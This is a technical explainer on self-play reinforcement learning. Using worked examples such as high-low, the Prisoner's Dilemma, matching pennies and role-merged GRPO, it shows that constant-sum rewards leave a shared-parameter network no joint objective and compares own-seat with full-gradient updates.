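# Why constant-sum rewards give shared-parameter self-play no joint objective

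## One network in two seats: self-play, returns and constant-sum rewards

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that tended to earn more. An early example is the checkers program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), which showed that a computer could learn to outplay its own programmer. Tesauro's backgammon network, described in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, later came close to the level of the world's best players. More recently, language models have been trained by playing text games against themselves.

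In self-play, a single neural network often chooses the moves for both players, and in most of these games one player's win is the other's loss. If the two players' rewards always add up to the same number, every version of the network earns the same total, so training can't improve the network by maximizing that total.

### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

A policy is a rule that turns what a player sees into probabilities over its possible moves. When a neural network supplies the rule, its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and theta stands for the full list of them. Changing theta changes the probabilities. For example, a network that chose between two openings about equally often may come to choose one of them nine times in ten.

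An episode is one complete play of the game. The return is the total reward that one player receives over an episode. Board games usually pay a single reward at the very end, so there the return is just the result. (Some systems count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which is discounting; a plain total is enough for now.)

Training is difficult because a player learns whether it won, but not which of its moves won the game. Policy gradient methods handle this rather crudely, by crediting every move in an episode with the same return. They raise the probability of moves that preceded a high return and lower the probability of moves that preceded a low one, so a blunder in a won game gets reinforced too. Over many episodes this error averages out, because blunders occur more often in lost games than in won ones.

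The classic method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After each episode it applies

change in theta = α × (R − b) × S

where R is the return and α, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The baseline b is an estimate of the return that the player could have expected anyway, and the difference R − b is the advantage: positive if the episode went better than expected, negative if it went worse. S is the log-probability gradient. To get it, take each move the player made, find the direction in which theta would have to move to raise the logarithm of that move's probability fastest, and add these directions up over the episode.

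The logarithm corrects for how often the policy plays each move. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a rare move gets a larger update on the few occasions when the policy plays it. Without that correction, common moves would become more probable merely because they are played more often.

The smallest case has one decision, high or low, and one parameter, theta. Let the probability of high be p = 1/(1 + e^(−theta)). For this policy, S is 1 − p after a pick of high and −p after a pick of low. Suppose α = 0.1, b = 0 and theta starts at 0, so p = 1/2. If the player picks high and wins, receiving +1, theta rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p goes from 50% to about 51.2%. If the player instead picks low and loses, receiving −1, theta rises by the same amount, since 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.05.

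Individual REINFORCE updates are noisy and can point the wrong way, but Williams proved that, with one learning rate α for all parameters, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected return. Subtracting a baseline from the return does not change this average as long as the baseline does not depend on the moves in the episode, because S averages to zero over the policy's own choices. (In the example, S is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so the two contributions cancel.) A good baseline makes the updates less noisy.

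### One set of parameters in both seats

A seat is one player's position in a game, such as White or Black in chess. In shared-parameter self-play, one network with parameters theta chooses the moves in every seat. A developer could instead train a separate network for each seat.

In the literature, "self-play" covers more than one network playing both seats with the same parameters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also counts training against past versions of the program, which hold older parameters. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) uses the term for copies of a learning algorithm playing each other, and two such copies can learn separately, each from its own experience. The narrower arrangement matters here because any change to theta changes both players.

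Good play for the seller in a negotiation looks nothing like good play for the buyer. To let one network play both seats differently, researchers usually include a role label in the input that identifies the seat. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on two-player text games and puts the label in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes everything else the model reads. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same set-up. The parameters theta are identical in both seats, but the input differs, so the move probabilities can differ too. Because the seats share these parameters, an update from play in one seat also changes the parameters that choose the moves in the other. The network plays the two seats differently only to the extent that it has learned to use the label.

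Developers have practical reasons for sharing. One model uses less GPU memory than two. Liu and colleagues also describe an automatic curriculum, in which the network faces a stronger opponent in one seat whenever it gets better in the other. A fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses, which a network can learn to exploit without getting much better at the game. Generating the data also requires no human labour. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write new games for this kind of training. They point out that the game's own code computes who won, so nobody has to grade anything, and that developers can generate as many episodes as they want.

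Williams's theorem about REINFORCE assumes an environment that behaves according to fixed probabilities, but in self-play the opponent is part of each seat's environment and changes with every update. In the usual treatment, described by Li and colleagues, the update takes each seat in turn as the learner and treats the other seat's moves as part of the environment, as if a frozen copy of the current network had made them. It then adds the two seats' gradients together. The opponent is fixed during a single update, so the theorem applies to each seat's gradient. After the update, the new network replaces the frozen copy, and the problem changes slightly.

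Ordinary self-play therefore gets two training signals from each episode. It credits the first seat's moves according to that seat's return, R1, and the second seat's moves according to R2. It never uses one seat's return to credit the other seat's moves, even though theta produced both sets of moves.

### Constant-sum and zero-sum games

A two-player game is constant-sum if R1 + R2 equals the same number c in every possible episode. It is zero-sum if c is 0.

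Chess can be scored so that the two players' returns sum to 1 or to 0. Tournaments give 1 point for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so c = 1. Programmers often use +1, 0 and −1 instead, so c = 0. Subtracting 1/2 from each return and doubling the result converts the first scale to the second. The subtraction acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged, while the doubling has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The value of c therefore doesn't matter, as long as it is the same in every game.

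Points in league football are not constant-sum. A win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1 for each side, so a decided match yields 3 points in total and a drawn match only 2. Two teams that agreed to take turns winning would each average 1.5 points a match, compared with 1 if they drew every time, and would gain at the expense of the other teams in the league.

The words "in every possible episode" are needed for the same reason. Suppose the returns sum to +1 in some episodes and −1 in others, and the sum averages 0 under the current policy. That game is not constant-sum, because a different theta might make the episodes with the larger total more likely.

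The running example is a small zero-sum game called high-low. Each seat picks high or low without seeing the other's pick. High beats low, for +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and equal picks score 0 for both. Each cell below gives R1 and then R2.

| | Seat 2 picks high | Seat 2 picks low |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 picks high | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Seat 1 picks low | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The two rewards in every cell add up to 0. High is the better pick whatever the other seat does, because it turns a loss into a draw against high and a draw into a win against low. The rules are the same for both seats, so the network doesn't need a role label, and the one-parameter policy from the REINFORCE example can play the whole game. A single number p, the probability of picking high, then describes both players.

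### The question and the claim

Could training push the two copies towards something that benefits both?

In many games, a network playing both seats can improve both returns at once. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each prisoner serves 7 years if both confess and 2 years if both lie. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. A network that played both prisoners and switched from confessing to lying would save each of them 5 years, so a single theta could reach the better outcome. Ordinary self-play might not make that switch, because it credits each seat only with its own return, and confessing always shortens a prisoner's own sentence.

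DiGiovanni and Zell sort such cases using Pareto dominance, a standard notion from economics. In their version, one outcome dominates another if it makes every player better off by some minimum amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual lying dominates mutual confession. In the high-low game, no outcome dominates another. The obvious bargain, in which both seats always pick low, gives each seat 0, the same as if both always picked high. With a role label, the network could arrange for seat 1 to win every time, but seat 2 would lose as much as seat 1 gained.

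A joint objective here is a quantity that both seats' rewards would push theta to raise. The natural candidate is the summed return J(theta), the expected value of R1 + R2 when theta plays both seats. Any change to theta that raised both seats' expected returns would also raise J, so if J is constant, no change can raise both.

When one network with parameters theta plays both seats of a constant-sum game, no change to theta can raise the sum of the two seats' returns. The gradient of that sum is therefore zero, and the two seats' rewards give theta no joint objective.

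Li and colleagues note that the return averaged over both seats of a zero-sum game is identically zero, so they define the training objective separately for each seat. Liu and colleagues describe one model optimising for opposing objectives, and name this as a possible source of unstable training. The network still learns, and neither group concludes otherwise. Theta can change a lot while J stays constant, as long as one seat loses what the other gains.

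The claim is also only about the reward. It doesn't imply anything about what goals a trained policy will have, or how two copies will behave toward each other after training. A language model starts self-play with tendencies from its earlier training, and a constant summed return provides no gradient to remove them.

Four assumptions stand behind it:

- Exact constancy: R1 + R2 equals c in every possible episode, including draws, forfeits and games that break off early.
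- Two players: the game has exactly two seats, and theta fills both of them.
- A fixed reward function: the rule that turns an episode into R1 and R2 does not itself change as theta changes.
- No outside terms: training adds no reward beyond what the outcome of the game pays to the two seats.

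## Why the summed-return gradient is zero, worked on small games

The summed return J(theta) is the average of the total reward R1 + R2 over all possible episodes, with each episode weighted by its probability under theta. In a constant-sum game the total is c in every episode, and the probabilities add up to 1, so J(theta) = c.

Changing theta makes some episodes more common and others rarer, but every episode has the same total return, c, so J stays at c and its gradient is zero. Even replacing the whole network with a different one would leave J at c.

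The proof uses all four assumptions. The total return must be exactly constant so that every episode's probability is multiplied by the same number, c. The reward function must be fixed because theta could otherwise change an episode's rewards as well as its probability. The policy with parameters theta must play both seats of a two-player game so that R1 + R2 accounts for all of c; in a three-player game with a constant total, two players can both gain if the third loses. Finally, J must contain only R1 and R2 because another term, such as a bonus for short games, would add its own gradient.

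### The same result from the policy gradient

A longer derivation is worth having because it shows which part of the gradient ordinary self-play leaves out.

The probability of a single episode is the product of the probabilities of seat 1's moves, seat 2's moves, and any chance events, such as dice rolls. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Theta doesn't affect the chance events, so the gradient of the sum has terms only for the players' moves, and it equals S1 + S2.

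J adds up probabilities times totals. To differentiate it, differentiate the probabilities, and recall that the gradient of a probability is the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. The result is

gradient of J = E[(R1 + R2)(S1 + S2)]

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, derives the one-player version in the same way. In one step, it uses the fact that the environment does not depend on theta, so the return of a given episode has no gradient. This step relies on the assumption of a fixed reward function. If theta could change the rewards, the formula would need an extra term, the average gradient of R1 + R2.

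In a constant-sum game, c replaces R1 + R2 and moves outside the average:

gradient of J = c × E[S1 + S2]

This is zero because S1 and S2 each average to zero. At any single move, the probabilities of the available options add up to 1 for every theta, so their gradients add up to zero. The gradient of an option's probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so this sum is the average of the log-probability gradient for that move. The average is zero at every move, whatever happened before it, so the total over an episode also averages to zero.

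OpenAI's tutorial calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. It also implies that subtracting a baseline from the return doesn't change the expected gradient. *KL for a KL* (2026), a paper on training one language model to match another, uses the lemma to justify a baseline for the reward on each token (a word or piece of a word). When the total return is always c, the whole total can be treated as a baseline, and subtracting it leaves a return of zero, which provides no learning signal.

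If c = 0, the product (R1 + R2)(S1 + S2) is zero in every episode. For any other c, it is zero only on average, and individual episodes add noise.

### Own-seat and cross-seat terms

Multiplying out (R1 + R2)(S1 + S2) gives four products, which fall into two pairs:

- own-seat terms: E[R1 S1] + E[R2 S2]
- cross-seat terms: E[R1 S2] + E[R2 S1]

The summed-return gradient consists of own-seat terms, which credit each seat's moves with that seat's return, and cross-seat terms, which credit each seat's moves with the other seat's return.

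Under a constant sum, R2 = c − R1. Substituting this into one of the cross-seat terms gives

E[R2 S1] = c × E[S1] − E[R1 S1] = −E[R1 S1]

because E[S1] is zero. The same calculation with the seats exchanged gives E[R1 S2] = −E[R2 S2]. The cross-seat terms are therefore equal and opposite to the own-seat terms, and they cancel for each seat separately. Any change in seat 1's moves that raises seat 1's expected return lowers seat 2's by the same amount.

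Ordinary self-play treats the opponent's moves as part of the environment, so it uses only the own-seat terms. This is why the network learns even though the gradient of J is zero.

Martin and Sandholm (2025) encountered the cancellation while designing a training method in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*. Their network takes a description of a player as input and outputs that player's strategy, so one set of parameters can serve infinitely many players. The simultaneous gradient, the standard rule for training several players at once, differentiates each player's utility (its expected return) with respect to that player's own parameters. In a shared network, no player has its own parameters. Martin and Sandholm point out that applying the rule anyway in a two-player zero-sum game would leave the parameters unchanged, because the two players' gradients would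 be equal in size and opposite in direction.

The solution, the shared-parameter simultaneous gradient, copies the network at each step. It picks a player at random and uses the copy for that player's strategy and the original network for everyone else's. Then it differentiates that player's utility with respect to the copy's parameters only, and scales the result up to account for sampling only one player. In a two-seat game, the average of this update equals the sum of the own-seat terms.

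The gradient depends on whether the method differentiates with respect to the copy or the original, even though both hold the same numbers. Martin and Sandholm illustrate this with the function xy² at x = y = 1, where the derivative is 1 with respect to x and 2 with respect to y. Setting y = x everywhere gives x³, whose derivative at 1 is 3, the sum of the two. Differentiating with respect to the copy corresponds to keeping the 1 and dropping the 2.

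In their experiments, which included firms choosing how much to produce and players avoiding crowded places, the players' regret (what a player could still gain by changing only its own strategy) fell towards zero. This is good evidence that own-seat updates can train a shared network. But all of these games had a continuum of players, so they don't test the two-player zero-sum case that motivated the design.

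Other methods separate the seats in similar ways. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains a language model on preference judgements between pairs of answers. Each step differentiates the learner's score with the opponent held fixed at the current policy. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) computes a separate update for each player, starting both from the same shared parameters, and averages the two results. Its updates also include a term for the interaction between the players, so they are not purely own-seat.

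### The high-low game in numbers

In the high-low game, let seat 1 pick high with probability p and seat 2 with probability q. The network has only one probability, so p = q, but using two letters makes it possible to track which seat an effect comes through. Seat 1's expected return is

E[R1] = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

and seat 2's is q − p. The table below gives the slope of each return by each probability.

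| | Through seat 1's moves (p) | Through seat 2's moves (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1's return, p − q | +1 | −1 |
| Seat 2's return, q − p | −1 | +1 |

The own-seat terms, on the main diagonal, add up to +2. The cross-seat terms, the other two entries, add up to −2, so the total is 0. These values hold for every p.

Ordinary self-play follows the +2, so the network picks high more and more often. Measuring the slopes in theta rather than p multiplies each one by p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2. The own-seat terms then total 0.5, so with the learning rate of 0.1 from the REINFORCE example, an average step raises theta by 0.05.

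### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

For comparison, take a Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards instead of prison years. Each seat receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. The totals are 6, 2 and 5, so the game is not constant-sum. Let p and q now be the probabilities that seat 1 and seat 2 cooperate, with p = q = 1/2.

A seat lowers its own return by cooperating. It loses 2 points against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) and 1 point against a defector (0 instead of 1). The average loss is 1.5, so the slope of a seat's return with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1.5. The other seat gains much more from the switch, 3 points if it is cooperating and 4 if it is defecting, for an average of 3.5.

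| | Through seat 1's moves (p) | Through seat 2's moves (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1's return | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Seat 2's return | +3.5 | −1.5 |

The own-seat terms add up to −3 and the cross-seat terms to +7, so the summed-return gradient is +4. More cooperation would raise the summed return, but ordinary self-play reduces cooperation because it leaves out the cross-seat terms.

Neither update's direction depends on the starting point. For every p, the own-seat terms sum to −2(1 + p), which is negative, and the summed-return gradient is 6 − 4p, which is positive. The own-seat update therefore leads to mutual defection, with 1 point for each seat, while the full gradient leads to mutual cooperation, with 3 points each.

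In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) note that standard reinforcement learning agents trained on their own returns in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma typically end up defecting unconditionally. They add that training both agents on their collective return would lead to constant cooperation.

### Joint part and competitive part

It would be easy to conclude that ordinary self-play ignores the summed return. In fact it always includes half of the summed-return gradient, as an algebraic identity shows:

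R1 S1 + R2 S2 = ½ (R1 + R2)(S1 + S2) + ½ (R1 − R2)(S1 − S2)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity. Both products contain ½ R1 S1 and ½ R2 S2, which add up to the left-hand side. The mixed terms R1 S2 and R2 S1 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

After averaging over episodes, the left-hand side is the own-seat terms. The first product on the right becomes half the summed-return gradient, which is the joint part of the update. The second becomes the competitive part, which depends only on the difference between the two returns. When the returns sum to a constant, the joint part is zero, so the competitive part is the whole update.

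In the high-low game, the joint part is 0 and the competitive part is +2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at p = 1/2, the joint part is half of +4, or +2. Since the own-seat terms add to −3, the competitive part is −5. In this second game, self-play pushes the two seats towards cooperation, but it pushes them more strongly towards beating each other.

The same split exists at the level of payoffs. Kalai and Kalai observed in 2009, as *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) reports, that every two-player game is the sum of a team game, in which both players always receive the same amount, and a zero-sum game. There is only one way to make the split. The team payoff is half the sum of the two players' payoffs, and seat 1's zero-sum payoff is half the difference. For the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives:

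| | Team game: each seat receives | Zero-sum game: seat 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Only seat 2 defects | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only seat 1 defects | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

The zero-sum column is the high-low game at stakes of 2.5, with defecting in place of picking high. The own-seat terms of the high-low game are 2 at stakes of 1, so here they are −5, negative because p is now the probability of cooperating. Ordinary self-play on the team column alone would give +2. The joint and competitive parts are therefore the gradients that self-play would give on the two component games separately.

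At other values of p, the joint part is 3 − 2p and the competitive part stays at −5. The joint part never exceeds 3, so the competitive part is always larger in magnitude. In a constant-sum game, the team column would contain c/2 in every row, so no change in play could improve it.

### No joint objective, but sometimes another objective

Training can't increase J if J is constant, but it may still increase some other function. In the high-low game, one such function is the probability of picking high. Seat 1's expected return is p − q, its own probability of picking high minus its opponent's, so p measures a player's strength, and each update increases it. If training raises the network's p from 0.5 to 0.9, the new network still averages 0 in each seat against itself, but it averages +0.4 against the old one.

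*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every network has a rating such that the expected result between two networks is the difference of their ratings. In such a game, the same parameter direction improves a network fastest against every opponent. The own-seat terms point in that direction, so following them raises the network's rating. The summed return stays at zero because both seats' ratings rise together.

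The Elo system used in chess is closely related to this idea and converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. The best direction is still the same against every opponent, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that the gradient nearly vanishes against a much weaker opponent, because the learner already wins almost every game. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner.

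Other zero-sum games have no rating function. In matching pennies, each seat shows heads or tails. Seat 1 wins 1 point from seat 2 if the coins match, and loses 1 point if they differ. The seats need different strategies, so a network that plays both needs a role label. Let p be its probability of heads when the label is seat 1, and q its probability of heads when the label is seat 2. Both belong to the same network, and the simplest version has one parameter for each. Seat 1's expected return is

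E[R1] = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and seat 2's is the negative of this. The own-seat update changes p in the direction that raises E[R1] and q in the direction that raises E[R2]:

update to (p, q) = (2(2q − 1), −2(2p − 1))

Suppose seat 1 shows heads 75% of the time while seat 2 plays evenly, so p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. The update is (0, −1), and seat 2 starts to favour tails in order to avoid a match. Once q is below 1/2, p falls, since seat 1 now does better by showing tails. When p drops below 1/2, q rises again, and p follows it. With very small steps, the pair (p, q) travels in a circle around (1/2, 1/2) and returns to where it started. (Larger steps make it spiral outward.)

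No function can increase all the way around a closed loop, so this update is not the gradient of any function. Mixed partial derivatives give a more general test. If the update were the gradient of some function F, its two components would be the partial derivatives of F with respect to p and q. Differentiating the first component with respect to q and the second with respect to p would then give the same result, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Here the results are +4 and −4. Using theta instead of the probabilities multiplies both by the same positive factor, so they still have opposite signs.

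*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) applies this test to games in general. It collects the derivatives of the players' updates in a matrix and splits the matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, all the cross-derivatives agree and the players jointly follow the gradient of a single function, called a potential. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is called Hamiltonian, after the equations for frictionless motion in physics, and the players' updates preserve a quantity analogous to energy. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest example, a game with losses xy and −xy. Apart from a change of scale, this is matching pennies. The preserved quantity is half the squared distance from the equilibrium, which is why the path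 is a circle.

Some zero-sum games behave differently. The 2018 paper includes one in which player 1 controls x and has the loss x² + y², while player 2 controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²). The losses always sum to zero, yet the two updates together descend the function x² − y². A potential's maximum can also be bad for the players. The Prisoner's Dilemma passes the cross-derivative test because both cross-derivatives are −1, and its own-seat update climbs −(p + q + pq), which is highest when both seats always defect.

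The high-low and Prisoner's Dilemma networks each have one parameter, and any smooth update to a single parameter is the derivative of some function. Circling requires at least two parameters, but not role labels. Balduzzi and Garnelo's 2019 paper describes the disc game, in which each network is a point on a disc. A network at (v1, v2) has expected return v1w2 − v2w1 against an opponent at (w1, w2). If the same network fills both seats, the own-seat update is (2v2, −2v1), which again moves the network in a circle. The disc game contains rock-paper-scissors, because three points spaced evenly around the centre beat one another in a cycle.

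Most games lie between these cases. The same paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game between such networks is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, in which each network's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Self-play makes reliable progress on the transitive component, but on the cyclic component a network can beat its latest predecessor and lose to an older one. In two strongly cyclic games about dividing limited resources between contests, methods that trained against a population of earlier networks greatly outperformed self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, similarly warns that in games with hidden information, such as poker, self-play can oscillate and produce policies that are easy to exploit.

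### Training methods that follow the full gradient

Some training methods include the cross-seat terms, and an agent trained with them learns nothing from a constant-sum game. The simplest is reward sharing, which gives both seats the total R1 + R2 instead of their separate returns. The update rule doesn't have to change, because each seat's return now includes the other's, and the own-seat terms become the full gradient of J. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this changes the update at p = 1/2 from −3 to +4. In a constant-sum game, every episode gives each seat c regardless of who won, so the advantage is always zero once the baseline has reached c.

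The cross-seat terms can also enter by accident. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up that scores the same answer in both roles of a zero-sum game, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

Black-box search reaches the same result without calculating gradients. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes evolution strategies, which add random noise to theta to create a population of slightly different networks. They score each network and move theta towards the noise that came with high scores, weighting each sample by its normalized reward. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune every parameter in language models that have billions, and report better results than established reinforcement learning methods on several measures.

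Suppose a developer applied this to self-play by having each noisy network play both seats and scoring it by the total return. In a constant-sum game, every network would score exactly c, so no sample would be above or below average, and the scores would give no direction in which to move theta. More samples or larger noise wouldn't help, because J is the same for all networks, not just those near theta.

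Scoring only seat 1's return doesn't solve the problem. In the high-low game, a noisy network that picks high 60% of the time in both seats still averages 0 in each. In matching pennies, the role label lets the network play differently in each seat, so seat 1's return can rise, but one way to raise it is to make seat 2 lose deliberately. Scoring seat 2's return as well would add an equal and opposite gradient.

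Adding the noise in only one seat does work. A network that picks high 60% of the time averages +0.1 against the original at 50%, and the search can follow that difference. Martin and Sandholm describe a more efficient version for players with separate strategies. It perturbs all the players at once with independent noise, but multiplies each player's utility only by that player's own noise. This estimates the own-seat terms of a smoothed version of the game without differentiating the game or the network. So a black-box method can learn from a constant-sum game too, as long as it credits each seat separately.

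Aghajohari and colleagues include the cross-seat terms on purpose, because they want agents that cooperate with copies of themselves. They add a self-play step that differentiates one seat's return through the moves of both seats. In symmetric games, the resulting gradient has the same direction as the gradient from reward sharing. In a short repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with this step learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Agents trained without it still copied the opponent but opened by defecting. Aghajohari and colleagues note that the step would have no effect in a zero-sum game, because its gradient is zero.

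## Two published proofs that the training signal cancels

Aghajohari and colleagues claim that the self-play step has no effect in a zero-sum game, but they prove it only for symmetric games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues prove that one way of scoring a language model's answers in a zero-sum game cancels the whole update, even the own-seat terms that ordinary self-play learns from.

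### One seat's return, differentiated through both seats

Best Response Shaping trains an agent against an opponent called the detective, which approximates the best response to the agent's current policy. The aim is an agent that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so that the detective does best by cooperating. But a rational opponent will tolerate some defection as long as cooperating is still its best option, and an agent can learn to exploit this. Such an agent may fail to cooperate with a copy of itself.

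Aghajohari and colleagues added the self-play step to prevent this. After each self-play episode, theta moves in the direction R1 (S1 + S2). The average of this step is

E[R1 S1] + E[R1 S2]

which is one own-seat term and one cross-seat term. Seat 2's return doesn't appear at all. The step changes seat 1's moves to suit seat 1, and changes seat 2's moves to suit seat 1 as well.

In a symmetric game, this has the same direction as reward sharing. A game is symmetric if a player's return depends on the two strategies but not on which seat the player occupies. Swapping the seats in any episode gives another episode, in which seat 1 sees and does what seat 2 saw and did, and vice versa. The same network plays both seats, so the swapped episode is as likely as the original, provided the starting positions are equally likely from either side. Seat 2's return in the swapped episode equals seat 1's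 return in the original. Averaging over all episodes therefore gives E[R1] = E[R2] for every theta.

Each seat's expected return is therefore half of J, so the gradient of E[R1] is half the gradient of J. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at p = 1/2, for example, the slopes of seat 1's return were −1.5 through its own moves and +3.5 through the other seat's. They add up to +2, which is half the summed-return gradient of +4. If the symmetric game is also zero-sum, J is zero for every theta, so the step is zero. In the high-low game, the two slopes are +1 and −1, which add up to zero.

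Aghajohari and colleagues tested the step on two games in which the total reward does vary. One was a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 point if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Agents trained without the step played what the paper calls cynic tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies the other player's previous move. The opening defection matters most when two copies meet, because two perfect cynics then defect in every round and lose 12 points each, compared with 6 each for two players of ordinary tit-for-tat.

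The other test was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins, each in one player's colour. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) gives the usual rewards: +1 for taking any coin, and −2 for a player when the other takes a coin of their colour. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds 1 to the players' total reward, and taking one of the other player's colour subtracts 1. Agents trained with the step averaged 0.33 against themselves, close to the 0.34 that two agents earn when both always cooperate. Agents trained without it did not cooperate with themselves, and they exploited an opponent that always cooperated.

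The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the Coin Game agents without the step also had a higher learning rate and a larger store of past agents for the detective to practise on, and there were only three training runs of each kind. Still, the results from the two games support the same conclusion.

Self-play does not make an agent cooperative in the same way if the update lacks the reward-sharing term. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024), a related method for reciprocal cooperation, also trains one agent against itself in the Coin Game, but its update credits each seat with its own advantage and adds a term for influencing the opponent. Removing self-play from LOQA changed the results only slightly, although the agents became somewhat less cooperative with themselves.

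### What symmetry adds

In a constant-sum game, a single seat's return is constant only if another condition ties it to the sum. In the proof above, that condition is symmetry.

Matching pennies is zero-sum but not symmetric, because a match pays seat 1 and costs seat 2. With a role label and the same p and q as before, differentiating E[R1] = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) through both seats gives

update to (p, q) = (2(2q − 1), 2(2p − 1))

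At p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the update is (0, +1), whereas ordinary self-play gave (0, −1). Seat 2 now moves towards heads, which helps seat 1. If training continues, both seats end up always showing heads, with returns of +1 for seat 1 and −1 for seat 2. Seat 1's return has then reached its maximum, while the sum of the returns has stayed at 0 throughout.

So if a developer applied the step to an asymmetric zero-sum game, the result would be nonzero, and the network would learn to lose on purpose in one of its seats. Assigning the seats at random fixes this. White moves first in chess, so the two seats differ, but a contest between two chess programs is symmetric if each is equally likely to play White. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) explains shared policies with a similar example, in which two people submit chess algorithms and a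 good submission must cope with every situation it might face. With random seats, the expected reward for a network playing its own copy is the average of E[R1] and E[R2], which is c/2 for every theta.

Averaging the seats' values directly has the same effect. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to act as a learning rule that reads an agent's experience after each match and outputs a change to the agent's policy. They judge the rule by the agent's performance over a lifetime of 100 matches. Against most opponents, they score the rule on the agent's own value (its expected discounted reward), but when two agents with the same rule meet, they credit each agent with the mean of the two values.

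In repeated matching pennies this mean is always zero, so self-play adds no gradient, as Lee and colleagues note. Self-play gets 40% of the weight at the start of training, so 40% of the training signal is missing in this game and the rule has to learn from its other opponents. Those opponents evidently provide enough signal, because the finished agent beat every opponent in the matching pennies tournament. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the mean can rise, and two copies of the agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

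### One answer scored in both roles

Nie and colleagues' proof concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores them. *Seirênes* (2026) gives an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rest of the update works as in REINFORCE, with some refinements that limit the size of each step.

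In this case the prompt contains the payoff table of a zero-sum game. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the model's answer proposes a strategy for both players. A natural way to turn this into self-play is to score every answer twice, r as the row player and −r as the column player, and put both rewards into one group. Nie and colleagues call this role-merged GRPO.

Suppose the model writes two answers, A and B, with row rewards of 0.7 and 0.1. The group then contains the four rewards 0.7, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.1. Their mean is 0, because every reward appears with its negative, and their standard deviation is 0.5. In the table, g(A) and g(B) are the log-probability gradients of the two answers.

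| Answer and role | Reward | Advantage | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as row player | 0.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 g(A) |
| B as row player | 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 g(B) |
| A as column player | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.4 g(A) |
| B as column player | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 g(B) |

A's contributions cancel, and so do B's. The same happens with any number of answers and any rewards. If every reward is 0, the standard deviation is also 0 and the division fails, but then there is nothing to learn from.

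Using the row rewards alone would have given a mean of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.3, and advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B. The model would have become more likely to write A and less likely to write B, but scoring the answers a second time removes the information needed for that update.

The training signal cancels because the same answer is used in both seats, not because of the normalization. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in every GRPO group add up to zero. This is ordinarily harmless because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different answer. Giving each role its own group wouldn't help. The row group would assign +1 to A and −1 to B, the column group would assign −1 to A and +1 to B, and each answer's total would again be zero. REINFORCE without normalization has the same problem, because r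 g(A) − r g(A) is zero.

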